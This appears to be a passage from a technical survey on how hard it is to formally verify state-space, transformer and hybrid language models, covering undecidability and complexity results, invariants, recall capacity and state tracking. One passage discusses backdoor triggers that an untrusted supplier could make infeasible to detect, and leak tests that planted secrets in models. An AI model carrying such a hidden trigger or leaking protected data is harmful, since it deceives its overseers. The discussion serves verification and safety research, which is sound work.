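- The second layer recovers the previous program state. It encodes program states as lists of zeros and ones, and updates one number per entry by r_t = r_{t−1}/4 + x_t. If the current x is 0, then r_t lies between 1/4 and 1/3 when the previous x was 1, and between 0 and 1/12 when it was 0. If the current x is 1, both ranges move up by 1. The ranges never overlap, so a small ReLU network can read off the previous entry. A feed-forward part then checks that the program allows the step and that the counters have permitted values, and outputs a positive number if something is wrong.
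- The third layer adds up the errors, again with a transition of 1. The model accepts if the total is zero and the last program state is the halting state.

The model therefore accepts some text if and only if the machine halts, so an algorithm for satisfiability would solve the halting problem. For a machine with 100 program states, each layer is only 209 numbers wide. All three transitions are diagonal and the same for every token, so the result covers both S4-type and Mamba-type models in Alsmann and Lange's general form.

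Fixing the number of state variables does not make exact verification easier if each variable can hold unlimited information. Here the counters can grow without limit, and the numbers in the second layer store the whole text in their digits.

The construction also works for text generation, where it needs only the first layer. The last token gives the current program state, and the two counters determine which instruction comes next. With greedy decoding, the model writes out the machine's run. Whether it ever writes the halting token is undecidable, even for a single fixed prompt.

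Alsmann and Lange show that the result still holds if the precision grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. A counter can't exceed the number of tokens, so 20 bits are enough for a million tokens, and the second layer still works if rounding removes its older digits. But the formats used in practice have fixed precision. A counter stored in bfloat16 gets stuck at 256 because 257 rounds back to 256. In float32 the same happens at 16,777,216.

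### Transitions below 1

The counters and the error total need a transition of exactly 1, which Mamba's exact update rule excludes. With a transition a slightly below 1, old contributions fade. After n inputs of 1 or −1, the total is off by at most about (1 − a)n²/2. The readout can recover the exact count only while this error is below one half, which allows about 1/√(1 − a) tokens. For a transition of 0.9991, the slowest in the first of Humphries and Midgley's order-book models, this is 33 tokens. Under Mamba's own formula, their boxes allow timescales of about 10^(−21), and a cell using them could count about 30 billion tokens in exact arithmetic. For any fixed transition below 1, though, the count eventually becomes wrong, so the proof no longer holds.

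Alsmann and Lange do not settle the case where every transition is below 1. For their general form, the answer follows from a different classic problem. Suppose each token adds one string of digits to an upper row and another to a lower row. Token A adds 1 above and 12 below, and token B adds 21 above and 1 below. The text AB makes both rows read 121. Emil Post proved in 1946 that no algorithm can decide, for every list of tokens, whether some text makes the two rows equal.

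A state-space model with two state numbers can compare the rows. To add a digit d (1 or 2) to a row, it replaces that row's number h with h/4 + d. Both numbers start at 0. Token A changes them to 1 and 2.25, and token B then changes both to 1.5625. Different rows give different numbers, so a readout of 1 − |h_1 − h_2| equals 1 exactly when the rows match. Each token multiplies each number by at most 1/4 before adding to it, and both numbers stay between 0 and 8/3. Satisfiability is therefore undecidable even for strongly contracting models with a bounded state, if the arithmetic is exact.

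This argument needs precision that grows in proportion to the length of the text, at two bits per digit, so it does not apply to logarithmic precision. It also assumes that transitions can be chosen freely for each token. Mamba computes its transitions through a normalisation and an exponential function, and whether those formulas can produce exactly the right values is a separate question.

An operator would rarely care whether two numbers are exactly equal. In this model, everything before the last six tokens changes each number by less than 0.001, so a program can try every combination of six tokens to check whether the two numbers ever come within 0.01 of each other. It fails only if the smallest distance between them is almost exactly 0.01. Contraction makes approximate questions decidable, but the number of combinations can be enormous. With a transition of 0.9991, an input takes about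 7,700 tokens to fade to a thousandth of its original weight, so the program would have to try combinations of thousands of tokens.

### A fixed number of bits

In a real computer every number has a fixed number of bits, so a fixed-state model has finitely many states and satisfiability becomes decidable. How much computation it needs is the next question. Complexity theory sorts decidable problems into classes by how the time or memory needed grows with the length of the question:

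- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time.
- co-NP contains the problems for which every "no" has such a proof.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXPTIME is like NP, but the proof may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.
- EXPSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

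A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

The upper limit for fixed-width arithmetic comes from repeated states. Suppose a model accepts a text of 100 tokens, and its state after token 75 is the same as after token 40. Deleting tokens 41 to 75 leaves the rest of the run unchanged, so the model also accepts the shorter text. The shortest accepted text therefore never repeats a state before its last token, so it can't be longer than the number of possible states. With L layers, d numbers per layer and b bits per number, there are 2^(Ldb) states. Alsmann and Lange give a looser limit of 2^(2Ldb) tokens.

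Mamba-2.8B's state holds 5,242,880 numbers at 16 bits each, which gives 2^83,886,080 possible states, so a decidable problem is clearly not always feasible to solve. Even the lunar-lander controller with 64 memory units would have 2^1,024 states at 16 bits per unit, or about 10^308.

Exact verification needs only a modest amount of memory. A program that could always guess the right next token would only have to store the current state and a count of the tokens so far, which for Mamba-2.8B take about 10 megabytes each. Savitch's theorem turns any such guessing procedure into an ordinary program that uses roughly the square of the memory, which puts the problem in PSPACE. For Mamba-2.8B, the ordinary program would need about a petabyte. A data centre could provide that, but the program would take far too long to run.

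Alsmann and Lange prove that the problem is also PSPACE-hard for models with input-dependent diagonal transitions, even with only 6 bits per number. They translate formulas of temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, into state-space models. For example, a model can track whether "p has held ever since q" with a single number that is 0 or 1. It sets the number to 1 when q holds, then multiplies it by 1 at each later step where p holds and by 0 where p fails. Temporal formulas can require a text to list all n-bit numbers in order, so the shortest accepted text can be exponentially long in n. For n = 64, it has more than 10^19 tokens, and testing shorter texts would find no accepted text.

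This translation requires a transition that depends on the input. For models with constant transitions, Alsmann and Lange prove only that the problem is NP-hard, and its exact complexity is open. If the number of bits is part of the problem instance and written in binary, the upper bound rises to EXPSPACE.

Fixed-width models also have properties that could simplify a proof. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) shows that if a diagonal model whose transitions have no negative entries reads the same token repeatedly, its output eventually stops changing. A verifier could run such a model on a repeated token until the state stops changing, which would also cover every longer repetition.

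Limiting the length of the text makes the problem decidable at any precision. If the limit is written in unary, as a row of that many strokes, the problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because a program can check a proposed text within the limit by running the model on it once. To show that it is NP-hard, Alsmann and Lange let each token stand for a column in a table of numbers. The model adds up the chosen columns and accepts if the totals match a given target and no column occurs twice. An accepted text therefore exists only if some set of columns has the right sum, and deciding whether such a set exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

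A limit of 131,072 tokens takes only 18 digits to write in binary, so the text can be exponentially longer than the input to the verification problem. When the limit is written in binary, the problem for diagonal models is PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME.

### The same questions for transformers

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange had earlier asked the same question about transformer encoders, in which each token can attend to later ones, and found it undecidable, even at logarithmic precision (*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, 2024). Their transformers use hard attention, which gives all the weight to the tokens with the highest score, and a position encoding that contains both the position i and the sum 1 + 2 + … + i. In their proof, the text lists coloured tiles row by row, and attention heads compare each tile with its neighbours. The question is undecidable because no algorithm can decide, for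 every set of tiles, whether some arrangement satisfies all the rules about which tiles may touch.

It was unclear whether ordinary softmax attention would give the same result until *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved that it does, for models with two attention layers and no position encodings or masks. It shows that such a model can check whether the counts of different tokens satisfy a polynomial equation. For example, the model can accept a text with x copies of one token and y of another exactly when x² − 2y² = 1, as when x = 3 and y = 2. Undecidability follows because no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

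Neither architecture is easier to verify at unlimited precision, but a difference appears with a fixed number of bits. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers in which each head attends to a single position. If several earlier positions share the highest score, the head can choose the most recent one. Satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete for these models, although they need only a fixed number of bits per value.

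The extra difficulty comes from retrieval. A text can describe a table with 2^n columns by writing an n-bit address next to each entry. An attention head can find the most recent entry with the same address, which is the entry directly above in the table. This lets a transformer of polynomial size check that each row follows correctly from the one before, while a recurrent model would have to keep a whole row of 2^n entries in its state. Bergsträßer and colleagues use the rows as binary counters to construct transformers whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) tokens, which is about 10^308 for n = 10.

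The result depends on how the head breaks ties. If it picks the earliest match among the preceding positions, the problem's complexity drops to NEXPTIME. The satisfiability problem for the encoders in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* is also in NEXPTIME if they use fixed-width arithmetic and a periodic position encoding.

| Setting | Diagonal state-space model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited or logarithmic precision | undecidable | undecidable |
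| Length limit in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Length limit in binary | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed number of bits, any length | PSPACE-complete | in NEXPTIME or EXPSPACE-complete, depending on the attention |

Among models of similar size, the last row seems to favour fixed-state models. But Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove that, at fixed precision, some tasks need a recurrent or state-space model exponentially larger than the transformer needed. If an equivalent fixed-state model replaced the transformer for those tasks, the extra size would cancel this advantage. The result also concerns hard attention, and they leave the corresponding question for softmax attention open.

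When prompt length is limited, the difficulty of verification depends less on the choice of architecture than on its details. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, ask whether any prompt of limited length makes a model reveal protected information. For deterministic models in general, finding a leak is NP-complete and certifying that there is none is co-NP-complete. Sampling makes exact certification harder because a verifier has to count how many of the possible random choices lead to a leak. The counting is unnecessary if the model makes only one random choice, at the end, from a table of probabilities, but in ordinary generation each sampled token affects the next.

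Some attention models are easy to certify. Take a single attention head that gives token i the positive weight b_i and the value v_i, and suppose the model leaks if the weighted average exceeds s. Multiplying out the denominator turns this condition into

b_1(v_1 − s) + b_2(v_2 − s) + … > 0

Each token contributes its own term, so a program can find the worst prompt by choosing the token with the largest term at every position. For 1,000 positions and 128,000 possible tokens, this takes 128 million evaluations instead of 128,000^1,000. Feng and Stiller extend the method to models with earlier layers that look at only a few neighbouring tokens. With two heads in the final layer, or two layers that each attend to the whole text, a program can no longer choose each token independently, and certification is co-NP-complete again.

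They also measured how often partial tests miss leaks by planting secrets in language models and running all 4,096 prompts of a fixed pattern for each secret. In 30 cases, at least one prompt revealed the secret. A random selection of 256 prompts would have missed every leak in 41 per cent of these cases on average. Complete checks are feasible for such small sets of prompts, although the result can depend on how the program runs the model. In one of 48 cases, processing prompts in batches gave a different verdict from processing them one at a time.

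### Deciding whether an invariant exists

A verifier could check whether an invariant of a certain shape can prove a claim, which is an easier question than whether the claim is true. *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (2019), by Nathanaël Fijalkow and colleagues, calls such an invariant separating because it contains the starting state and excludes the bad ones. The answer depends on the permitted shapes and on the operations in the loop.

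If the invariant's shape is a template with a fixed number of constants, and the loop uses only linear arithmetic and comparisons, then whether a suitable invariant exists is decidable. The one-variable model in the previous section is such a loop. It replaces h by (h − 1)/2 if h is above 0 and by (h + 1)/2 otherwise, and h must never exceed 0.9. An interval from l to u is a suitable invariant if l ≤ −0.5 and 0.5 ≤ u ≤ 0.9. A program can derive such conditions and check that they have a solution. *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* (Monniaux, 2026) explains that the problem is also decidable for intervals and other fixed templates in any number of variables. However, the general decision procedures do not scale, so practical tools use other methods.

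The question is harder for polyhedra, shapes with flat faces, when the number of faces is unlimited. In *Completeness in static analysis by abstract interpretation, a personal point of view* (2022), Monniaux reports that the problem is decidable when the number of faces is limited. Attempts to prove the unlimited case undecidable had failed by then, and colleagues had begun to call it the Monniaux problem. A 2017 paper, *On the decidability of the existence of polyhedral invariants in transition systems*, had proved undecidability only for loops that also use nonlinear arithmetic. In September 2026, Monniaux proved undecidability for linear arithmetic with six variables.

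The proof again starts from a machine with two counters. Four more variables follow it:

- After each step of the machine, the program raises t by 1 and adds the new t to y, so that y = 1 + 2 + … + t.
- It then copies both values into t′ and y′ and counts back down, subtracting t′ from y′ and then lowering t′ by 1, until t′ is 0. By then y′ is also 0, and the machine takes its next step.
- The bad event is that y′ is negative when t′ reaches 0. This never happens, whether the machine halts or not.

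If the machine halts, the run visits finitely many states, and Monniaux constructs a polyhedron that proves the claim. If it runs forever, t′ takes arbitrarily large values, and any polyhedron that contains all the visited states must contain a ray along which t′ grows. On that ray y′ grows at most in proportion to t′, while in the actual run it grows with the square of t′. Far enough out, the ray contains states where y′ is too small, and counting down from one of them leads to the bad event. So a polyhedral invariant exists exactly if the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide whether it does.

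The undecidability here comes from a poor choice of template, because the claim is true in both cases and easy to prove with a different one. The equations 2y = t(t + 1) and 2y′ = t′(t′ + 1) hold at the start and every step preserves them, so y′ = 0 when t′ = 0, whatever the machine does.

*Polynomial Invariants for Affine Programs* (Hrushovski, Ouaknine and colleagues, 2018) gives an algorithm that computes the strongest polynomial equations that always hold among a loop's variables. It applies to loops where any update from a finite list can happen at each step, and each update multiplies the variables by a fixed matrix and adds fixed numbers. An open-loop layer in which each token triggers its own fixed update has this form if the coefficients are rational. Greedy decoding doesn't, because the next update depends on a comparison between scores.

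Equations are often poorly suited to describing a contracting state, though. In open loop, the one-variable model can reach infinitely many values between −1 and 1. A polynomial in one variable that isn't zero everywhere has only finitely many roots, so the algorithm finds no useful equation and can't even prove that h stays below 2. The algorithm is more useful for models that count, where it would find relations like the earlier one between bracket counts and position.

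### Proofs for particular models

Undecidability doesn't prevent a proof about a particular model, just as the halting problem doesn't prevent a proof that a particular program halts. The theorem in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* also doesn't rule out methods that sometimes answer "unknown". Humphries and Midgley's box covers every Mamba layer that uses the exact update rule, however hard satisfiability is, because it proves only a simple claim.

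A program can search for a polyhedral invariant by trying all polyhedra with rational coefficients one after another and checking each by reasoning about a single step. At the same time, it can search for a run that violates the claim. One of the two searches eventually ends unless the claim is true and no polyhedron can prove it. A similar search was possible for the joint spectral radius.

With a fixed number of bits, every true safety claim has an inductive invariant, since the reachable set itself is one, but the size of its description is an obstacle. If every safe model had an invariant of polynomial size that a program could check in polynomial time, PSPACE would equal NP, which few researchers expect. Some safe models therefore presumably have only very large invariants. Feng and Stiller draw the same conclusion for limited prompts, assuming that NP and co-NP differ.

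These results don't show how common hard-to-verify models are. The hard examples have weights chosen to simulate a machine or a logical formula, and a model trained on text may contain nothing similar. But its millions of state numbers could still interact in ways that no short invariant describes, so the theorems give no reason to expect that verifying it will be easy. Developers can also reduce the difficulty somewhat by discarding a model they can't verify and training another, or by adding a penalty during training, as Thapliyal did with the row-sum norm.

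A verifier who receives weights from an untrusted source does not have this freedom, because the supplier may have built in a trigger designed to be hard to find. Feng and Stiller cite earlier work showing that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting a backdoor in a classifier can be computationally infeasible, and so can activating one in a transformer without knowing the trigger.

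## What a model gives up by keeping its state fixed

When a model's state has a fixed number of bits, exact verification is decidable because the model has only finitely many states. For the same reason, the model can't distinguish all texts. A state of b bits has 2^b possible settings, so among any 2^b + 1 texts, at least two leave the model in the same state, and it continues both in the same way from then on. A verifier therefore has fewer cases to consider, but a user who asks about a detail that differs between the two texts gets the same answer for both.

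### Copying and the counting argument

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to bound how much a fixed-state model can copy. The model reads a random string of L tokens from an alphabet of size D and must repeat it. With greedy decoding, each state leads to a single output, so a model with b bits of state can copy at most 2^b of the D^L possible strings. It fails on at least a fraction 1 − 2^b/D^L of them, which is more than half if b is more than one bit below L·log₂ D, the number of bits needed to write the string down.

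For real models this limit is very high. Mamba-2.8B's recurrent state holds about 84 million bits at 16 bits per number, and a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits. The counting argument therefore only rules out reliable copying of random texts longer than about 5.4 million tokens.

Actual models fail much earlier. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with the Pythia transformers at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They gave each model a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer did better than the largest Mamba model, although the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting ordinary text. The largest Mamba model never succeeded in copying a 300-token text whose words had been shuffled.

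A transformer can copy a string by finding where the last n tokens occurred earlier and writing the token that followed them. This works as long as no run of n tokens occurs twice. In a random string of 1,000 letters, the chance of a repeated run is below 8.5 per cent for n = 5 and below 0.0005 per cent for n = 8. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can do this, and that its width only has to grow with the logarithm of the string's length, since the cache stores the string itself.

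Fixed-state models did much better when the question came first. In one test, the model had to find what followed a short run of letters in a longer string. When the run came before the string, Mamba and an older recurrent network solved the task perfectly, even on strings longer than those in training, because they only had to look for that run. When it came after the string, they did poorly on longer strings. Checking a rule that is known in advance, such as a ban on one password, therefore takes very little memory, while recall takes a lot if the model gets the question only after reading the text.

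### Unused capacity

In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) found that the state can usually hold far more than a model learns to store in it. They trained a transformer and four fixed-state models, each with about 340 million parameters, on the same 15 billion tokens. The fixed-state models were DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, Gated Linear Attention and Kimi Delta Attention, a version of the gated delta rule.

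The fixed-state models predicted most tokens about as well as the transformer. The difference was concentrated in the 1.7 per cent of tokens that complete a rare pair already seen in the same text. It was largest for rare tokens that had appeared only once before, at least 512 tokens earlier and after the same word or word piece. On these tokens, the fixed-state models' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher, so they assigned the correct token roughly half the probability that the transformer did.

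To measure capacity directly, Lindqvist and Orvieto trained small models to memorise random key-value pairs and return the value when the key reappeared. The number of pairs a model could retrieve grew in proportion to the size of its state, at about one pair per 32 state numbers. Changing the number of parameters made little difference. At 16 bits each, 32 numbers hold 512 bits, whereas a pair takes at most 24 bits to write down, so the models were far from the counting limit. A single layer with the state size used in the language models still retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a text of 16,000 tokens.

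Ordinary training doesn't bring out this ability. DeltaNet trained this way predicted only 56 per cent of the tokens correctly when repeating a 2,048-token passage, compared with 95.4 per cent for the transformer. At 4,096 tokens, it did about as well as if it had not read the passage. Extra training on copying raised its accuracy to 99.8 per cent with the same state size, but reduced its accuracy at predicting text it had not seen from 49.4 to 22.4 per cent.

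A milder method worked better. During the last fifth of training, Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated some sentences within each text and gave more weight to tokens that distant context helps predict. The fixed-state models then matched the loss of a normally trained transformer on distant repeated pairs, but became slightly worse at general prediction.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) added hybrids to the comparison in *Olmo Hybrid*. They trained models with the same number of layers, width and data at each of seven sizes, up to 1 billion parameters. For the largest size, the table shows the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of test material in mathematics, code and general reasoning (lower is better).

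| Model | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.72 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.677 |
| Hybrid, three Mamba-2 layers per attention layer | 0.698 |
| Hybrid, three Gated DeltaNet layers per attention layer | 0.669 |

A fixed state therefore need not make a model worse on average, but it does make pure recall harder. In a test where the model had to look up one entry in a list of random zeros and ones, the hybrid was always right and the transformer was almost always right. The pure Gated DeltaNet model was right 83 per cent of the time with 64 entries and 68 per cent with 128, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

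### Contraction against memory

Forgetting is useful for proofs, because it lets a verifier ignore all but the most recent tokens. In a layer whose transitions never exceed some a below 1 and whose state numbers all lie between −M and M, everything older than k tokens can change a state number by at most

2M·a^k

If ε is the largest difference the verifier can tolerate, it needs

k ≥ ln(2M/ε) / ln(1/a)

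With M = 1 and ε = 0.01, k is 51 for a = 0.9 and 5,296 for a = 0.999.

To prove that a forbidden token never appears in text of any length, the verifier then has to check only texts of up to k tokens. For texts of exactly k tokens, the forbidden token's score must stay far enough below the highest score that a state difference of ε couldn't change which token is chosen. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about 10^260 texts of 51 tokens, too many to check one by one, so the verifier would have to give the unrolled network to a solver. But 51 copies of the network would cover text of every length, so unrolling would no longer be limited to a fixed horizon.

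The calculation assumes a single layer whose last k inputs and coefficients don't depend on earlier text. In a deeper model, the second layer approximately meets this assumption only after the older text has almost stopped affecting the first layer's output, so the windows add up. For 64 layers with a = 0.9, they total 3,264 tokens, and the small differences that remain in one layer can still change the transitions in the next.

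The same formula shows how much the model forgets. With a = 0.9, a name mentioned 51 tokens ago can't move any state number in that layer by more than 0.01. For a state number to keep half of an input's effect after 4,096 tokens, the transition must be at least 0.99983, which lengthens the verifier's window to about 31,000 tokens. A selective layer can keep its transitions near 1 most of the time and erase the state only when needed, but a proof that covers every text has to use the largest transition the layer allows.

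Lindqvist and Orvieto showed experimentally how decay affects recall. They trained single layers with states of equal size to copy 4,096 random tokens, and froze the state while the model wrote the copy.

| Update rule | Tokens copied correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear attention, no decay | 91.4% |
| DeltaNet, no decay | 90.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet, one decay factor per head | 88.0% |
| Gated Linear Attention, one decay factor per head | 83.7% |
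| Gated Linear Attention, one factor per channel | 66.8% |
| Kimi Delta Attention, one factor per channel | 48.5% |

The last two models could have learned factors close to 1 in every channel, but in many channels they didn't, so those channels kept erasing what they had stored. Strong decay may still suit ordinary language, since Kimi Delta Attention had the smallest recall deficit of the four fixed-state language models.

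None of these layers had a limit imposed on its transitions. The training penalties used by Thapliyal and by Zubić and Scaramuzza barely reduced accuracy, but their tasks, classifying short comments and forecasting, did not require looking up an exact detail from far back. A language model that has to do so would probably lose much more accuracy, though it is unclear whether anyone has measured this.

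### Keeping track of a changing situation

Some tasks require a model to remember only a few bits, but to keep them indefinitely. If someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups, following the ball means remembering which cup it is under and updating that at every swap. Researchers call this state tracking. A simpler example is parity, the task of determining whether the text so far contains an odd number of 1s.

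No contracting recurrence can reliably compute parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) at every length. Take two texts that differ only in their first symbol, 1 in one and 0 in the other. Their parities are always opposite, so the model has to keep its two states apart however long the texts get, but contraction brings the states closer with each symbol the texts share.

Mamba cannot compute parity at a fixed number of bits because its transitions are always positive, even though they can come arbitrarily close to 1. Alsmann and colleagues proved that the output of such a model eventually stops changing on a text made up only of 1s, while the parity changes at every token. A single state number could track parity if its transition were −1 for each 1 and 1 for each 0.

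Following the five cups is harder still. Merrill and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that S4 and Mamba can only solve problems in the class TC⁰, even if their precision grows logarithmically with the length of the text. This class contains problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is. Following the cups is not in TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, which most researchers believe is larger. Transformers have the same limitation. Merrill and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Sarrof and others showing that linear recurrences have an advantage on some simpler tracking tasks. One such task is remembering the latest position of a switch, for which a model can erase the old value whenever a new one arrives.

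The delta rule can represent a swap if its writing strength β can go up to 2. Take a state with two entries and the key k = (1, −1)/√2, which has length 1. The transition I − βkkᵀ is then

[[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] for β = 1

[[0, 1], [1, 0]] for β = 2

The first matrix replaces both entries with their average, which erases the difference between them. The second swaps them. It has an eigenvalue of −1, which is why researchers speak of allowing negative eigenvalues. Mamba-3's rotating states can produce the same sign change with a half turn.

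Merrill and colleagues tested this with short programs that repeatedly swap the values of five variables, after which the model had to give the final value of one variable. A Gated DeltaNet model with negative eigenvalues was almost always right at every length tested, while the transformer's accuracy dropped rapidly. Without negative eigenvalues, the Gated DeltaNet model was right only 21 per cent of the time after 64 swaps, barely better than guessing.

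A second test combined tracking with recall. The variables held positions in a long list of zeros and ones, and after the swaps the model had to look up the entry at one of those positions. Only the hybrid with negative eigenvalues stayed close to perfect. Merrill and colleagues also proved that such a hybrid can solve this task at every length and that neither type of layer can solve it alone. For transformers, the proof assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

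A swap preserves every distance between states, so the formula for k gives no finite window. Without a gate, the state can also grow steadily when β is 2, which makes bounds on a single run harder to prove. Olmo Hybrid's layers have a gate, but one that stayed at 0.999 would halve the magnitude of a stored arrangement after 693 tokens.

It is unclear whether this ability helps a model predict ordinary text. Merrill and colleagues found that loss improved with scale in almost the same way with and without negative eigenvalues. They also report that two well-known hybrid families, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, do not use negative eigenvalues, which makes their recurrent layers easier to bound.

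### Texts longer than those in training

A fixed-state model can process text of any length with the same memory, but it often stops working well on texts longer than those it was trained on. To look for the cause, Lu, Huang and colleagues (*Mamba Modulation*, 2025) measured the norm of the state (its length as a vector) in every layer of a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters. The table gives the largest norms they found on two collections of text.

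| Tokens | ProofPile | PG19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 131 | 159 |
| 2,000 | 175 | 161 |
| 4,000 | 893 | 166 |
| 8,000 | 1,331 | 876 |
| 16,000 | 1,142 | 1,241 |
| 64,000 | 1,158 | 1,243 |

The state levels off, but on long texts it reaches values that short texts never produce. Slow cells can explain this. A cell with a transition of 0.9999 and a constant input covers only 18 per cent of the distance to its final value in 2,000 tokens, but 99.8 per cent in 64,000. If the training texts were 2,000 tokens long, the rest of the network was never trained to handle the larger values.

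Lu and colleagues found both very slow and very fast cells in every layer. Earlier studies had attributed poor performance on long texts to the accumulated timescales, which make distant inputs vanish. Lu and colleagues instead changed the trained matrix A so that the slowest cells decay faster and the fastest ones more slowly. This improved performance on long texts in cases where adjusting the timescales did not. Their theoretical explanation assumes random, constant transitions, so it is at best approximate for a selective model.

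The box invariant still holds on texts longer than the training texts, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's output makes sense. Contraction would help. If the window k is shorter than the training texts, every later state is close to one that can arise within k tokens, so a longer text can't push the state into an entirely new range.

Transformers also have trouble with unfamiliar lengths, and how much trouble depends on how they encode positions. When Jelassi and colleagues trained models to copy strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings became longer. A transformer with a specially designed position encoding copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models on passages of up to 4,096 tokens. Their transformer, which like many others encoded positions by rotating keys and queries, fell to 3 per cent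 accuracy at 8,192 tokens. DeltaNet still predicted 62 per cent of the tokens correctly at 16,384.

### The models in use

In 2026, some of the largest openly released language models used mostly fixed-state layers but kept some attention layers. *Kimi K3* (2026), a technical report, describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context of 1 million tokens. Kimi's model card lists 93 layers, 69 of them fixed-state layers that use Kimi Delta Attention. The other 24 use attention over the whole text, with compressed keys and values. According to SemiAnalysis, these are every fourth layer and the last one in the configuration file.

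Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models follow nearly the same pattern. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examined three of them, with 40, 48 and 60 layers, and found that exactly a quarter of the layers in each use full attention. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) gives the ratios for two smaller models, Granite-4.0-H and RecurrentGemma.

| Model | Fixed-state layers per attention layer | Share of layers with full attention |
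|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.9 | 26% |
| Qwen3.5 | 3 | 25% |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | 3 | 25% |
| Granite-4.0-H 1B | 9 | 10% |
| RecurrentGemma 2B | 2 | 0%, attention covers only 2,048 tokens |

Only RecurrentGemma has a fixed-size state, because its attention layers use a sliding window. Falcon-H1 doesn't fit the table because it runs attention and Mamba side by side within each layer.

Moonshot changed the attention layers again in November 2026. Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that each of the 24 attention layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for every query instead of reading the whole text. The layers make a new selection at every step and can choose any earlier token, so the cache still grows and a verifier can't treat them like sliding windows.

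*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 59 documented releases from 14 model families up to September 2026. It found that hybrids had become more common, but designs remained varied, and the strongest open models still relied on retrieving individual tokens. The survey marked architectures as undisclosed when their developers had not published enough about them, so it can't show what share of all language models in use have fixed-state layers.

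Developers kept attention mainly for recall, which Merrill and colleagues give as a strong reason for building hybrids. They chose the share of attention layers in Olmo Hybrid by experiment. At sizes from 600 million to 1 billion parameters, using attention in one layer out of four worked better overall than one in two or one in eight, though all three hybrids beat the transformer. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens on RULER, a set of tests on long texts, while its predecessor Olmo 3 scored 70.9 with the same method of extending the context. Both models use full attention in a quarter of their layers, so the gain comes from replacing sliding-window attention with Gated DeltaNet and doesn't show that full attention is unnecessary.

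On long texts, these few attention layers also hold most of the memory. By Merrill and colleagues' figures, a hybrid that has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, and eight sets of keys and values in each attention layer, would have about 98 per cent of its state in the attention cache at 32,000 tokens.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested what the attention cache and the recurrent state each contribute. They gave small versions of Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 a text, deleted either the cache or the recurrent state, and then asked a question. With only the cache, the models kept 64 to 98 per cent of their normal accuracy at looking up items in a short dictionary or list. With only the recurrent state, they never found the right item. When the text contained an instruction to answer in a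 certain language, the recurrent state alone preserved 70 to 80 per cent of normal accuracy, and the cache alone about 1 per cent.

Deleting one memory puts a model in a condition that did not occur in training, which could explain part of these failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the cache from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99 per cent of cases, the answer contained the value from the first text, in the language specified in the second.

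The division of labour is less strict inside the network. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), the fixed-state layers in a hybrid also compute the query that attention uses to find the right token, but the information attention finds is stored in the cache. If a proof about such a hybrid replaces the attention output with arbitrary values, it discards the main route by which the model could repeat a password from the user's prompt.
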